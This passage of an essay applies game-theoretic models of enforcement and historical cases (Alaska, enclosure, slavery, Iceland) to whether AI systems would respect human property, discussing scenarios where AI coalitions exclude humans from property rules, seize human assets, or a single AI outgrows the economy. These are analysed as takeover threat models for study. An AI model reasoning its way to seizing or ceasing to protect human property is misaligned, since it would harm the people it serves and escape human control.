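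Only a unanimity rule, which lets any one member block a seizure, secures peace. The king can then seize nothing, so the throne is worthless and nobody fights for it. Majority rule does not prevent fighting, and neither does a rule that lets any two members block a seizure.

Li and colleagues then let the council change its voting rule. If an ordinary member makes the proposals, the council adopts unanimity. If the king makes them and the council doesn't already have unanimity, the members approve a move to dictatorship. They expect to fight for the throne under either the current rule or a dictatorship, and they prefer dictatorship because it gives the winner more to seize. They would like unanimity better, but the king never proposes it.

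Courts can substitute for a universal veto, but only under demanding conditions. Each seizure must damage everyone else's property enough that judges want to stop it, and enough of the judges must have no chance of joining the council later.

This may not apply to AI agents, for two reasons. First, Li and colleagues consider only strategies that ignore past behavior, except where it affects what players can now gain or lose, so a member's vote to protect another can't depend on whether that member protected it before. This rules out the kind of mutual defence that might make a weaker voting rule work. Second, they assume that the king obeys a veto. Their council members are equal apart from the king's office, whereas A and B could overrule D's veto by force as easily as they could seize D's property.

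### When attackers can trust one another

In the expulsion game, D was safe from A and B because B couldn't trust A. Anything that lets A and B trust each other can therefore endanger D, even if it looks like a protection.

Suppose defenders have an advantage, so that a coalition needs more than 60 percent of the group's power to expel the rest. A and B, with 90 of the 141 units of power, can still expel C and D. But A has only 56 percent of the pair's power, so it can no longer expel B. The pair is now self-enforcing, and it prevails because it is the weakest coalition that meets both conditions. Acemoglu and colleagues give a similar example with three agents and conclude that a higher threshold can make the ruling coalition smaller.

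Destructive fighting can have the same effect. Polborn and Polborn take three agents with powers of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, who are at peace when fighting destroys nothing and k is 2.2. They then assume that a fight destroys part of the resource, and that an even fight destroys more than a lopsided one. The strongest agent now attacks the weakest, and the middle agent stays out. If the attack succeeds, the two survivors leave each other alone, because a fight between them would destroy too much of the resource. By their formula, the attacker's expected share rises from 0.50 to about 0.52.

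Binding agreements among only some of the agents would be even more dangerous. In Acemoglu and colleagues' analysis, if agents can merge into parties that act as one, the weakest winning coalition forms a party and takes everything, even if its members could not otherwise have trusted each other. (Whether AI agents could make binding promises is a question for later.) In the four-agent example, that coalition is A and D, with 71 against B and C's 70. B and C, who kept their places when nobody could make a binding promise, lose everything.

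## Does the fear of being next protect the weak, or can the strong exclude them?

In the expulsion game, B wouldn't help A rob C and D, because that would have shifted the balance of power and let A rob B. A robbery can also frighten owners it leaves just as strong as before. If A takes D's property and gets away with it, C may conclude that its own property is no longer safe. C might then invest less in anything that others could take, spend more on defence and stop trading with A. If A foresees this, it may leave D alone even though it could win the fight.

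### Short people, Alaskans and the fear of being next

The economist Robin Hanson applied this kind of reasoning to intelligent machines in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), which compares living among robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need the inhabitants to respect their property, whatever else the inhabitants value. Hanson argues that once robots are vastly more capable than people, humans could live comfortably on what they own if the robots use the same law with humans as they use among themselves.

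Hanson's commenters repeatedly raised the possibility that robots would exterminate humans, and he replied the next day in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* with a passage from an essay he wrote in 1994. The passage argues that many groups could take over a society by force if their members coordinated, but that such revolts are rare because the members fear being the next victims. If short people killed all the tall people tonight, blond people, some of them short, might be the victims next week. Short people also have tall friends. Hanson adds that violence is more common between groups that geography and culture keep apart.

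Assadi applies this argument to property. After a seizure, every other owner has reason to fear that it may be next. Even an owner that is never robbed ends up worse off, because others stop working and investing, which leaves less to buy. A coalition of AIs that robbed humans would therefore damage the system its own wealth depends on. The argument doesn't require AIs to like humans or to need their labor, and the humans he imagines live entirely off land and shares. It doesn't require human instincts about ownership either. He doubts such instincts exist, since hunter-gatherers often forced skilled hunters to share their kills. An AI that wanted only paperclips could work, invest its wages and buy paperclips, and it would rebel only if it expected to get more of them that way.

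Assadi's main example is Alaska, where non-federal property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war. Assadi grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the biggest reason they don't take Alaska's wealth is that taking it would undermine trust in property everywhere and cause an economic catastrophe.

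Assadi's evidence for the catastrophe is Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and abolished private trade. In Daniel Filan's podcast interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says industrial output fell by 80 percent, the grain harvest fell by 40 percent, and Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 percent of their people. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so these policies can't explain the whole collapse. The Bolsheviks also threatened nearly every owner at once, whereas the danger for weak agents is that others will seize property from their group alone and think themselves safe.

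The enclosure of common land in England is a closer case. Between about 1760 and 1830, Parliament passed many enclosure acts, which ended the customary rights of poor villagers to graze animals and gather fuel on the commons. Many of these villagers got little or nothing in return. If landowners and manufacturers feared they would be next, the fear didn't stop them from investing, since these were the early decades of the industrial revolution.

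### How much does a robber have to lose?

At first glance, according to *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, a response to Hanson, creatures that could take humans' property would do so if its value, minus the cost of stealing it, was greater than the value of anything the humans might produce with it. Assadi's argument adds a later cost, which depends on how other owners react.

Suppose a seizure would bring an agent a single gain of G, after the costs of fighting. In every later period the agent would lose L, because its own property is less secure and because others invest less and trade less with it. The agent counts a loss in the next period as d times the same loss now, where d, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Its later losses are then worth

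dL + d²L + d³L + … = dL/(1 − d)

and it does better to refrain when G is at most dL/(1 − d).

If d is 0.9, the later losses add up to 9L, so an agent that could gain 20 refrains if L is at least about 2.2. The required L depends heavily on the agent's patience. It is about 0.2 if d is 0.99 and 20 if d is 0.5.

The condition makes the Alaska example more plausible. With a d of 0.9 per year, a permanent loss of $111 billion a year would cancel the gain from taking $1 trillion. That is about 0.4 percent of annual US output, so it would take only a small, lasting loss of confidence, not a catastrophe.

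But L depends on who else the other owners think the robbers will take from. It may be large if they think the robbers will take from anyone they can beat, and close to zero if they think the robbers will only ever take from Alaskans. If an agent can never be next and needs no trade, L is exactly zero, and the condition does not restrain that agent, however patient it is.

Fear has to be fairly strong to work without help from trade. Suppose A owns property worth 50, needs no trade and is perfectly safe at the moment. It could take 20 from D, but in every later period it would then run some risk of losing everything. With a d of 0.9, that risk has to be at least 7.4 percent per period to deter A. (The sum differs from the one above because A can lose everything only once.)

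A also ignores losses that fall on others, so if C stops investing after the robbery of D, A counts only the harm to itself. The robbers don't each need a large share of the spoils, either. If A and B split the 20, each goes ahead unless its own L is at least 1.1.

### Agents that expect to become obsolete

Filan doubts that useful agents would feel threatened. He argues that property rights are valuable because they let useful agents do their work. If humans no longer did any useful work, AIs could take away humans' property rights and keep them for everyone who did. AIs that do useful work would then have no reason to think they were next, because their own rights would still serve that purpose.

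Assadi replies by imagining a society in which humans are the least capable group, followed by basic, intermediate and advanced AIs. The basic AIs do useful work now, but better systems will probably replace them, and they will then live off their savings as the humans already do. If they have helped establish that the useless may lose their property, that rule will then apply to them. The intermediate AIs can expect the same later. He compares this to a rule that those who don't work don't eat, which is bad for anyone who plans to retire.

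Whether an AI robs humans depends partly on how soon it expects to become obsolete. Suppose a basic AI owns property worth 50, could gain 20 by robbing humans, and would lose everything under the new rule as soon as it became obsolete. With a d of 0.9, losing 50 in eight periods is equivalent to losing 21.5 now, and losing it in nine periods is equivalent to losing 19.4. So the AI refrains only if it expects to become obsolete within eight periods. With a d of 0.99, it refrains if it expects to become obsolete within 91 periods.

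This assumes that the advanced AIs will spare the basic ones if, and only if, the basic ones spare humans. If the advanced AIs will rob the basic ones in any case, the basic ones gain nothing by sparing humans. If a last generation of AIs knows that nothing will ever replace it, it may have no reason to spare the generation before it. That generation then expects to lose its property whatever it does, so it has no reason to spare its own predecessors. The same reasoning applies to each earlier generation, back to the first AIs, which have no reason to spare humans.

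Filan finds it plausible that AIs will keep improving long after they have made human work obsolete, but thinks they may eventually reach the most efficient design possible. Assadi answers that the economy could keep changing even then. Fashions change, and so do the best ways to organize a company, so an AI with a perfect grasp of engineering might still stop being in demand. He admits this is speculative. If he is right, no generation could be confident of being the last, so the fear of being next would still give each one a reason to protect the weak.

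AIs might also avoid obsolescence through upgrades. Assadi asks why humans couldn't upgrade too. Filan thinks upgrading would be harder for humans, because developers can design AIs with upgrades in mind, while human brains didn't evolve to be upgraded.

### Could the weaker AIs go on strike?

Even an AI that will never become obsolete may depend on others that will. Filan imagines that the smartest possible AIs make up 60 percent of the workforce, less capable AIs make up the other 40 percent, and humans do no work. Assadi says that if the smartest AIs rob the humans, the other AIs might fear that they are next and go on strike, or at least refuse to work for the same wages.

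Higher wages seem a more credible threat than a strike. Strikers give up their pay, and each would rather keep working while the others strike. But a worker that expects to lose its savings has less reason to work for money, so it will ask for higher wages even without an agreement among workers. Suppose the smartest AIs pay the others 40 per period. A 5.6 percent wage increase costs the smartest AIs 2.2 per period, which is just enough to outweigh a gain of 20 when d is 0.9. If the humans' property is worth 200 to the smartest AIs, wages have to rise by 56 percent to outweigh the gain from taking it.

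Filan points out that the smartest AIs could take the weaker AIs' property as well, and run copies of themselves on the captured hardware. Assadi thinks the weaker AIs could destroy that hardware first, since computers are easier to break than land. He also suggests that small, cheap models may always be best for simple, repetitive work, in which case the smartest AIs would have to replace the ones they destroyed. Filan replies that owners of very valuable computers will invest in making them harder to break, and he considers the question far from settled.

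Both sides of the deterrence condition will change over time. Humans now own nearly everything, but AI systems rely on human labor for chips, electricity and repairs. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most of the world's property because they will earn more, and an AI would then gain less by taking human property, relative to what it could lose. The worst time for humans would be in between, if the strongest AIs no longer needed anyone else while humans still owned a great deal.

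### Respecting AI property but not human property

Assadi's reply about obsolescence succeeds against a rule that lets the strong rob the useless, but AIs could instead adopt a rule that lets them rob humans. Even an obsolete AI will not become human, so AIs would have nothing to fear from this rule.

Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could easily distinguish between taking from humans and taking from AIs. If you saw a man take eggs from a hen in his barn, you would not conclude that he was a thief. In the same way, one AI could watch another take human property without expecting it to rob AIs. The two could agree on what belongs to each of them and leave humans out. Yudkowsky and Soares say both would prefer this to keeping up the fiction that humans own almost everything on Earth. If AIs can inspect one another's minds, they may not need to judge each other by how they treat humans.

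Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a real city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make all the big decisions. The two writers would expect humans to end up with the power, though they couldn't say when or how.

Hens and mice have never owned property, though, and nobody can explain a contract to them. Assadi takes up the researcher Katja Grace's argument that the main reason people don't trade with ants is that they can't communicate with them. If ants could understand an offer, people might hire them to clean the insides of pipes. Humans can understand offers from AIs. Assadi thinks humans could keep taking part in simpler kinds of business even if AIs develop kinds that humans can't follow. A man selling ice cream on a beach may not understand how Amazon works, but Amazon doesn't rob him. This example is weaker than it seems, because a government would punish Amazon if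 it did.

Filan observes that many animals seem to grasp the simple right not to be killed, and people kill them anyway. Assadi says that animals don't respect that right themselves. Filan answers that the argument never relied on such reciprocity. Fear of stronger AIs is supposed to make AIs spare humans, and by the same logic fear of AIs should make people spare pigs.

Assadi's best reply is that most people have never thought about how AIs might treat them, while AIs will know from the beginning that stronger AIs will follow. But people who work on AI risk have thought about it, and Filan's impression is that they are more likely than the general population to be vegetarian, though most still aren't. People may doubt that future AIs would care what anyone ate. But if that impression is right, it suggests that a vague fear of stronger successors doesn't change behavior very much.

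### What makes a membership line hold?

Slavery in the United States is a harder case for Assadi than hens or mice, because the people it excluded could understand laws and contracts. White Americans held Black Americans as slaves until the 1860s, while courts enforced property rights among whites. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the Supreme Court held that Black Americans, enslaved or free, could not be citizens. Slavery lasted for generations, and slaveholders had little reason to fear that other whites would enslave them next.

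A firm rule of law among members may do nothing for those it excludes. The law treated enslaved people as property, so their treatment arguably didn't break the rules that protected owners. Who counts as a member therefore matters more than how well the rules work among members.

Race gave slaveholders a marker that most people could recognize, and whites did not expect to find themselves on the wrong side of it. Height would work much less well in Hanson's example. It varies continuously, so wherever the killers drew the line, people just below it would worry that it might move. The line between humans and AIs is much sharper than that. The rule that robbers follow thus determines who has reason to fear them:

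| Rule the robbers follow | AIs that could be next |
|---|---|
| Take from anyone weaker | All but the strongest |
| Take from anyone who does no useful work | Any that may become obsolete |
| Take from anyone who can't use the latest methods of coordination | Any that may miss a future advance |
| Take from humans | None |

An AI still has to believe that its partners will stick to the rule. Assadi cites the German pastor Martin Niemöller, who at first supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews. Niemöller turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. The regime had not drawn the line where he expected.

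Whether insiders should expect to be excluded next depends partly on how stable their group would be without the outsiders. In the expulsion game, A, B and C can remain a stable group without D, so C need not fear that D's exclusion will lead to its own. But B has good reason to oppose excluding both C and D, because that would leave it alone with A.

AIs might be further divided by model family, generation, or which rival company made them. The easier those divisions are to see, the more an AI has to fear being excluded next once humans have been excluded. A shared marker doesn't guarantee unity either. White Germans and white Britons fought each other in two world wars, and both sides looked for allies on other continents.

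Insiders also have more to lose if they depend on the people they exclude. But cotton planters' heavy dependence on enslaved workers did not protect the workers, because the planters could force them to work. Outsiders are safer if the insiders need something from them that force can't obtain, such as willing cooperation or knowledge they could keep to themselves. Humans who live off their property may have little of this to withhold. As Assadi points out, they could still sabotage things AIs value, just as insurgents often do heavy damage to much stronger opponents. That would reduce G, the gain from robbing them, even if L were zero.

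### Would AIs settle on a different rule?

Assadi calls secure property a focal point, and accepts that his argument works only if AIs would lose more than they gained by switching to another one. He considers three alternatives, in which property rights belong only to a single superintelligent entity, only to entities with superhuman skill at coordination, or only to AIs because they are AIs.

The fear of being next wouldn't restrain a single dominant entity. Assadi told Filan that even if AIs get property rights, he puts the risk of human extinction or something comparable at roughly 5 to 10 percent. He attributes much of this risk to the chance that one AI, or a tightly coordinated society of AIs, rapidly outgrows the rest of the economy. He thinks the risk may be twice as high without property rights.

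AIs that could coordinate perfectly would not need property rules, because those rules exist to solve coordination problems. Assadi doubts that AIs will ever coordinate that well, since even fully rational parties can have private information or face commitment problems. As long as AIs have to predict one another's behavior from past actions, an AI that robs another has reason to worry about what others will learn from the robbery.

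He also expects AIs to differ widely in how well they coordinate. The less skilled ones would then have reason to oppose a rule that protected only the best coordinators. Filan thinks it very unlikely that humans already have every important form of coordination, or that exactly one remains to be discovered. This helps Assadi as long as more advances are to come. After the last one, Assadi would have to rely instead on the threat of a strike.

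The third alternative is the rule in the last row of the table. He replies from history that most natural ways to divide the world don't lead to war, and most wars don't lead to extermination. When wars did lead to extermination, he blames irrational ideologies, or forces that one side had built as a deterrent and then used to keep its threats credible. He sees no reason why AIs should unite against humans when they could form coalitions with humans, or various coalitions of AIs alone. But he thinks people could create a division between humans and AIs by denying AIs any rights. Slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate killing, as in Haiti in 1804, when Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the deaths of the French who remained there.

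But these are mostly reasons to doubt that AIs would go to war with humans. Humans could lose their property without a war or any hatred toward them if AIs stopped enforcing human claims. An AI with many human trading partners might oppose this, but one that dealt only with other AIs might not notice.

### Does gradual integration blur the line?

Assadi thinks AIs are most likely to rob humans if a powerful and sharply separate society of AIs suddenly meets human society. The nearest historical case he knows is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the rest of Australia about 12,000 years ago. By his account, the Tasmanians gradually lost much of their technology, and when Europeans arrived around 1800, they had no central authority that could negotiate. Colonists killed many of them in a brief war and sent the survivors to a penal colony, where they gradually died out. (Some Tasmanian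 women whom seal hunters had taken as wives do have living descendants.)

Assadi thinks the seizure was so complete because the gap in capability was enormous and the two peoples had never shared a system of property. He contrasts this with conquests that left many owners in place. Some Indian royal families kept their lands throughout British rule, and members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles. But by his own account, the Spanish treated the Aztec royals this way because it made Mexico easier to run. Conquerors with that motive may not spare people who are of no use to them.

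He argues that AIs will join the economy long before they could do without humans, because their abilities are so uneven. At the start of 2026, he wrote that the best systems beat almost all programmers at competition problems but couldn't fully replace junior developers. Because AIs like these have to work with people, he expects them to adopt human property law and their successors to be stuck with whatever develops from it. This is a good reason to expect some period of mutual dependence, but we can't infer from it how long the period will last, since particular weaknesses can disappear quickly.

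Shared ownership would also make humans harder to rob, because an attack on companies that AIs and humans both own would hurt both. But AIs could avoid this by canceling only the shares that belong to humans, which a company's records may identify. Enslaved and free Americans often lived in the same households and worked in the same businesses, yet the distinction between them persisted. So integration may make a sudden conquest less likely while still leaving it easy to tell who belongs to the protected group.

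The fear of being next may also do little to prevent partial seizures. Filan asks whether humans might keep their lives but lose a tenth of their property in a war. Assadi thinks this is much more likely if AIs have no property rights, but he expects wars and some seizures to continue either way.

He also accepts that partial seizure can be economically rational. His example is Thomas Jefferson's policy toward Native Americans, who would give up most of their land in partly coerced sales and receive tools and training for modern farming, though he doesn't claim that this was just. In the pillage game, X could similarly take 0.10 from Y without giving Z a reason to intervene. Other owners are less afraid when a seizure has a clear limit, so the fear of being next protects the weak better against total loss than against a series of small losses.

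The Cherokees adopted modern farming, but white settlers invaded their land anyway. Andrew Jackson's administration then broke its treaties with them and sent them to what is now Oklahoma. Assadi considers this irrational, because other tribes became less willing to negotiate with the United States and the wars against them became more costly. If he is right about these effects, the loss his argument predicts occurred, but the prospect of it didn't prevent the seizure. The settlers got the land, while the country as a whole bore the losses. The prospect of later losses deters robbers only if they will bear enough of those losses themselves.

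This case also makes Filan worry that one robbery could lead to others. Suppose it is never quite rational for an AI to rob humans, but each AI has a 0.5 percent chance of doing it anyway. If a hundred AIs act independently, there is a 39 percent chance that at least one will. After the first robbery, the others have less reason to hold back, because owners already feel insecure and one more robbery does the robber less harm. Assadi agrees that this is somewhat concerning. He suggests that AIs might police one another to protect the system, as he thinks the United States should have policed the settlers. Filan replies that the United States would have found it hard to police Andrew Jackson.

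## Who can enforce rules when no agent can overpower all the rest?

Filan's doubt about policing Andrew Jackson applies whenever the robber may be the strongest agent. The simplest theories of enforcement avoid this problem by assuming that one agent can overpower the rest.

### Order in the jungle

Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, model an economy in which force replaces trade. Agents have a fixed ranking by strength that everyone knows, and a stronger agent can take anything a weaker one has without any loss to itself. Each agent can consume only a limited amount. The economy is in equilibrium when no agent wants to take anything that a weaker agent holds or that is unclaimed.

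Suppose that four agents, A, B, C and D, listed from strongest to weakest, can each use only one of four data centers, and that they all rank the data centers the same way. A takes the best, B the second best and C the third, and D gets the worst. After that, no agent seizes another's data center. D's is safe only because no stronger agent wants it. If it became the best of the four, A would move in, B and C would each move up, and D would again have the worst.

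Piccione and Rubinstein prove that, under standard assumptions, such an equilibrium exists and is efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. If agents could consume without limit, the strongest would take everything.

These results do not cover coalitions. C and D together have 51 against A's 50, so they could drive A out of the best data center. C could move in, D could take C's old one, and A would end up with the worst. B would lose nothing, so it would have no reason to interfere. In his closing comments, Piccione writes that preliminary results suggest "coalition stability is a subtle issue."

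*The Market and the Jungle* (Carbajal, Gallardo and Martinelli, 2026) compares this kind of order with a market in which a public authority enforces property rights. In the jungle, people can't compensate each other with money, because no institution enforces contracts. If A takes a machine worth 10 to A and 30 to D, D can't buy it back for 20, though both would gain. When people have the same occupations in both economies, the market therefore produces at least as much total benefit as the jungle. Some people may still prefer the jungle if the market bars them from certain occupations. But the paper assumes public enforcement without explaining where it comes from.

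### A robber who stops others from robbing

Anderlini, Felli and Piccione (2024), in *The Emergence of Enforcement*, try to derive enforcement from power alone. In their example, two agents, Q and R, own 100 each, and Q is the stronger. If both cooperate, each has 110. An agent that wants to seize property must prepare for it instead of cooperating, for example by acquiring weapons. If Q prepares, it can take 80 from R at a cost of 40, which leaves Q with 140 and R with 20. Q prefers 140 to 110, so the two don't cooperate.

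Now P, who is stronger than both, joins Q and R. In the equilibrium Anderlini and colleagues describe, P takes 40 from each, while Q and R cooperate and keep 70 each. Q could still rob R, but the loot would make Q a better target, because the model makes it easier to seize from an agent that has itself seized a lot. P would then leave R alone and take 120 from Q, so Q would end up with 100 + 80 − 40 − 120 = 20 instead of 70.

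The working paper prints this last payoff as 0 because it puts the cost of Q's robbery at 60, after giving it as 40 earlier. The paper's general cost formula yields 60, but then Q gets 120, not 140, by robbing R when P is absent. The argument works with either number, because Q still does better to rob R when P is absent and to cooperate when P is present.

P punishes Q because a successful robber is the easiest agent to rob, and it has no interest in protecting R. P's presence still leaves R, the weakest agent, with 70 instead of 20, even though P robs R too, and it leaves Q worse off.

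This order is easier to sustain when there are more victims. P wants to seize a total of 80 from cooperating agents however many there are, so eight victims would lose only 10 each, while a robber would face P's whole attack alone. Anderlini and colleagues prove that with enough agents there is always an equilibrium in which only the top agent seizes anything, whatever the ranking among the others.

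In this model, a top agent makes order possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the same ranking can also have a much worse equilibrium. Suppose P stands above many lieutenants, each of whom is stronger than someone below. If all the lieutenants rob their subordinates, P spreads what it takes across all the lieutenants, so each loses little to P and keeps most of its loot.

The assumption that loot makes a robber easier to rob is also doubtful for agents whose property adds to their power. If Q seizes R's computing hardware, Q may become harder to attack. Anderlini and colleagues acknowledge that robbers could spend what they seize on defence, but leave this out because they want to explain how order begins, before anyone has complex defences.

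### What remains without an agent at the top

The model requires one agent to rank above each of the others, which is a weaker condition than dominance. In the four-agent example, A meets this condition because it can beat B, C or D one at a time. If B robs D, A can take the loot from B, because A has a power of 50 and B has 40. A could therefore deter single robbers with just over a third of the total power.

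But A's position depends on the others not joining forces. Any two of them can refuse to pay A, since even C and D have 51 between them. A also can't be trusted to punish a robbery it takes part in, such as a joint attack with B on C and D.

Anderlini and colleagues suggest that a top echelon could replace the single top agent under suitable conditions. They note that its members would have to coordinate, but they don't work out how. Something must still keep the members from jointly robbing everyone below them or turning on each other, so the question of who can enforce the rules remains open.

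### Sharing power with people who would lose it

*Guarding the Guardians* (Guimaraes and Sheedy, 2015) ties the answer to the size of the ruling group. In its model, everyone starts out identical. Each person in power adds a fixed amount of strength to the defence of the existing arrangement, and a rebellion succeeds only if the rebels' effort exceeds the defenders' combined strength. Both insiders and outsiders can rebel, but people join a rebellion only if they expect a place in the next ruling group.

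People outside the ruling group can invest, but they have to put in the effort before there is any product. The rulers would like to promise them a good return, because investment gives the rulers more output to tax. Once the product exists, though, the rulers would rather seize it. They can't solve this by bribing potential rebels, because whatever they give to outsiders comes from insiders, and whatever they give to insiders comes from outsiders. Either way, the group that loses has more reason to rebel.

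A ruling group can deter its members from seizing investors' property if it is larger than they will later want. Suppose that, once the investments are made, a new ruling group would have only ten members, because that size gives each of them the most. If the present group has twelve members, ten of them can stage a coup only by excluding the other two, who will fight to keep their places. The two have a defensive strength of 10 each, or 20 together, so each of the ten plotters must put in 2 units of effort. They will refrain unless the coup is worth more than 2 to each of them. A group that started with only ten members could seize the property without that effort.

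The two extra members needn't be investors or care about investors. They resist the coup because they would lose their own positions, so even an owner with no power can have some protection.

The protection is limited, however, because rulers share too little power. A new ruler is as dangerous as the existing ones and so must receive the same income, which leaves the others with less. Suppose a worker produces 10, a ruler's defensive strength is 10, and every investment yields 9 but requires between 1 and 9 units of effort, depending on the person, with all amounts equally likely. By Guimaraes and Sheedy's formulas, the rulers protect investors just enough for people to take 12.5 percent of the opportunities. A planner who cared about everyone equally and faced the same threat of rebellion would choose about 29 percent. Under the rulers' choice, someone who invests and produces 9 ends up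 with only 2 more than someone who doesn't invest, before subtracting the effort.

Guimaraes and Sheedy use this to explain why England's Stuart kings resisted sharing power with Parliament, although secure property would have let them borrow more cheaply. Sharing a larger revenue could leave the king with less than keeping a smaller one to himself.

A coup succeeds in this model if the plotters put in enough effort, so the excluded members protect investors by raising the effort required. Similarly, C and D can deter A and B by making victory take more effort than it is worth, even if they can't defeat them. But in the model, all rulers are equally strong, and plotters have to replace the effort of every defender they exclude. The four agents differ in strength, so A and B might need little effort to overcome C and D's 51 with their 90.

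The protection also disappears if the plotters can trust one another. If all twelve rulers could commit to seizing the investors' property and keeping all twelve in power, nobody would resist. Guimaraes and Sheedy compare this to a constitution that sets out the distribution of power on its first page and the limits on seizure on its second. If rebels had no way to rewrite the first page, the limits on the second would not be credible. Mistrust among the strong also protected the weak in the expulsion game.

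### When the strong accept the same law as everyone else

The rulers in that model gain from the investments of people they could rob. In *A Theory of Equality Before the Law*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020) ask when a similar dependence on others would lead an elite to give up its immunity from punishment.

In the model, everyone chooses how much effort to put into work that benefits the whole society. For members of the elite, this effort may just mean not expropriating others. Anyone who does less than their share loses other people's future cooperation. Ordinary people also face punishment by force, but the elite are at first immune to it.

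It is hard for the elite to commit to much effort when they are immune from punishment. If they accept punishment on the same terms as everyone else, they can commit to doing more. This makes future cooperation more valuable, so ordinary people also work harder to avoid losing it. The elite gain from this extra work, but they have to give up their immunity and work harder themselves.

Which effect is larger depends on how much force can extract. Suppose half the people belong to the elite and everyone counts the next period half as much as the present one. An effort of x contributes 2.4x − 0.4x², and each person's payoff is the average contribution minus their own effort. Solving Acemoglu and Wolitzky's equations for a mild punishment and a harsh one gives these payoffs:

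| Cost of punishment to an offender | Elite above the law | Ordinary people under that elite | Everyone under equal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.09 | 1.04 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.49 | 0.79 | 1.16 |

With the mild punishment, the elite do slightly better under equal law, so they accept it. With the harsh one, they can make others work hard without working hard themselves, so they keep their privileges. Ordinary people prefer equal law in both cases.

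Acemoglu and Wolitzky connect this result to ancient Athens. Bronze weapons had been expensive, and elites had monopolized them. Iron was cheap enough for many citizens to arm themselves, which made them harder to coerce. Solon, who took office in 594 BC, then banned the enslavement of citizens for debt and gave ordinary people better access to the courts. He was wealthy himself, and much of the elite accepted his reforms.

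But the model doesn't explain who would punish A. Its state isn't a player and has no preferences, so it punishes whomever the arrangement requires. Acemoglu and Wolitzky say that keeping real enforcers independent is an important problem and leave it to future work. The elite also has no reason to give up its immunity if the weak have nothing to offer that depends on their willing effort. If D lives entirely off its property, for example, A gets nothing from D in return.

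### Does more equal law last longer?

Gowder's expectation that broader law lasts longer depends only on the weak being ready to defend that law, not on what they produce. History seems to offer many counterexamples.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe English labor laws that began in the 14th century, when the Statute of Laborers let landowners compel people to work at set wages. Judges regularly imprisoned workers who left before their term was up. Parliament applied similar rules to all manual workers in 1823 and repealed them only in 1875. Medieval Europe had separate laws for lords, free commoners and serfs. In Sparta, a minority of citizens who called themselves equals ruled a much larger population of helots, who had very few rights.

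These cases don't refute Gowder, since other things were far from equal. Serfs and helots had little access to weapons, so their support would have added less to the law's defence than that of an equal number of armed people. The decline of the English labor laws even fits his view that law defends power people already have. Workers were organizing in trade unions, and Parliament had begun to extend the vote in 1832. In 1867, eight years before the repeal, it abolished whipping and imprisonment for workers who broke their contracts.

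The four-agent example shows that a new defender may add little. A, B and C have a law that protects only them, and are considering whether to include D. If one of the three attacks another, the victim and the third member can defeat the attacker without D. If A and B attack C, or A and C attack B, the victim loses even with D's help. D makes a difference only if B and C attack A. Their combined power is 70, while A has 50 alone and 71 with D. A, the strongest of the three, therefore has the best reason to extend the law to D, the weakest agent, though it would lose that reason if D's power fell to 19. So broad protection makes law more durable when the additional agents can change the outcome of a fight.

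### A body that only declares what counts as a violation

Even agents willing to enforce a rule may disagree about whether someone has broken it. Suppose A takes a server that D has left idle, and this puts D out of action. B thinks this is theft, while C thinks D had abandoned the server. Neither B nor C is strong enough alone to make A return it, but together they have 70 units of power to A's 50. B will hold back if it expects C to do nothing.

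*What is Law?* by Hadfield and Weingast models a seller who is tempted to cheat two buyers. Losing one buyer wouldn't deter the seller, but losing both would. The buyers disagree about what counts as cheating, so one might keep buying while the other boycotts. A common institution can help them coordinate, without any force of its own, by publicly classifying the seller's conduct. Each buyer can then boycott when the institution finds a violation and expect the other to do the same.

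Buyers lose something by joining a boycott, so they will take part only if they judge that the arrangement protects them often enough. Hadfield and Weingast use this to explain why law should have public, stable rules and give people a chance to argue about how those rules apply, features that people usually value for other reasons. A buyer that could never get its own complaints recognized would have little reason to join a boycott on somebody else's behalf.

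Athens had a procedure of this kind. As Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe it, citizens could vote once a year on whether to ostracize someone. If at least 6,000 were in favor, each citizen could write a name on a piece of pottery, and the person with the most votes had to leave the city for ten years on pain of death. The Athenians are known to have exiled only about 15 people this way in the Classical period, all of them famous statesmen. Everyone learned from the count at the same time whom the others would oppose, so no citizen had to decide alone whether to oppose a man like Themistocles, who had planned the victory over the Persians at Salamis.

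A verdict coordinates the power agents already have but can't add to it. It won't stop A and B from robbing D together unless the prospect of a verdict deters one of them before the attack. A boycott also wouldn't restrain an agent that no longer needs to trade.

### Medieval Iceland

From about 930 until the 1260s, Iceland had courts but no king, army or police. Chieftains and their followers met every summer at an assembly called the Althing, which made law and judged disputes. A court could award compensation or declare an offender an outlaw, whom others could kill without legal penalty. But the winner of a lawsuit had to carry out the judgment, with whatever help kin, friends and a chieftain would give.

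Icelandic law had a partial remedy for weak victims. They could transfer a claim to someone stronger, who would then pursue the case. If C robs D, D can't collect from C (21 to 30), but B can (40 to 30). D might get very little for the claim, since it is worth nothing if D keeps it. That needn't weaken the deterrent, because C has to pay the full amount whoever receives it.

The remedy works less well against the strongest. If A is the robber, B can't enforce the claim alone and must find an ally, which makes the claim less attractive to buy. A weak person who needed protection before a crime had no claim to sell and had to offer something else. In *Eyrbyggja saga*, a freed slave named Ulfar signs over his property to the chieftain Arnkel in exchange for protection from a violent neighbor. Ulfar is later murdered, and Arnkel takes the estate. The saga was written in the 13th century, more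 than two hundred years after the events it describes, so it is uncertain evidence for what happened to Ulfar. It does suggest that Icelanders knew weak people might have to give up the property they wanted to protect in return for protection.

Farmers in medieval Iceland had some bargaining power because they could choose which chieftain to follow. At first there were several dozen chieftaincies, and a chieftain who treated his followers badly could lose them to a rival. But a chieftaincy was a kind of property that its owner could sell, give away or leave to an heir, and one man could own several. By the early 13th century, a handful of families controlled most of them, and many farmers no longer had a real choice. The families fought one another for decades, until the Icelanders accepted the rule of the Norwegian king between 1262 and 1264. The king had been recruiting Icelandic chieftains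 to his service, so the concentration of power within Iceland wasn't the only reason they submitted.

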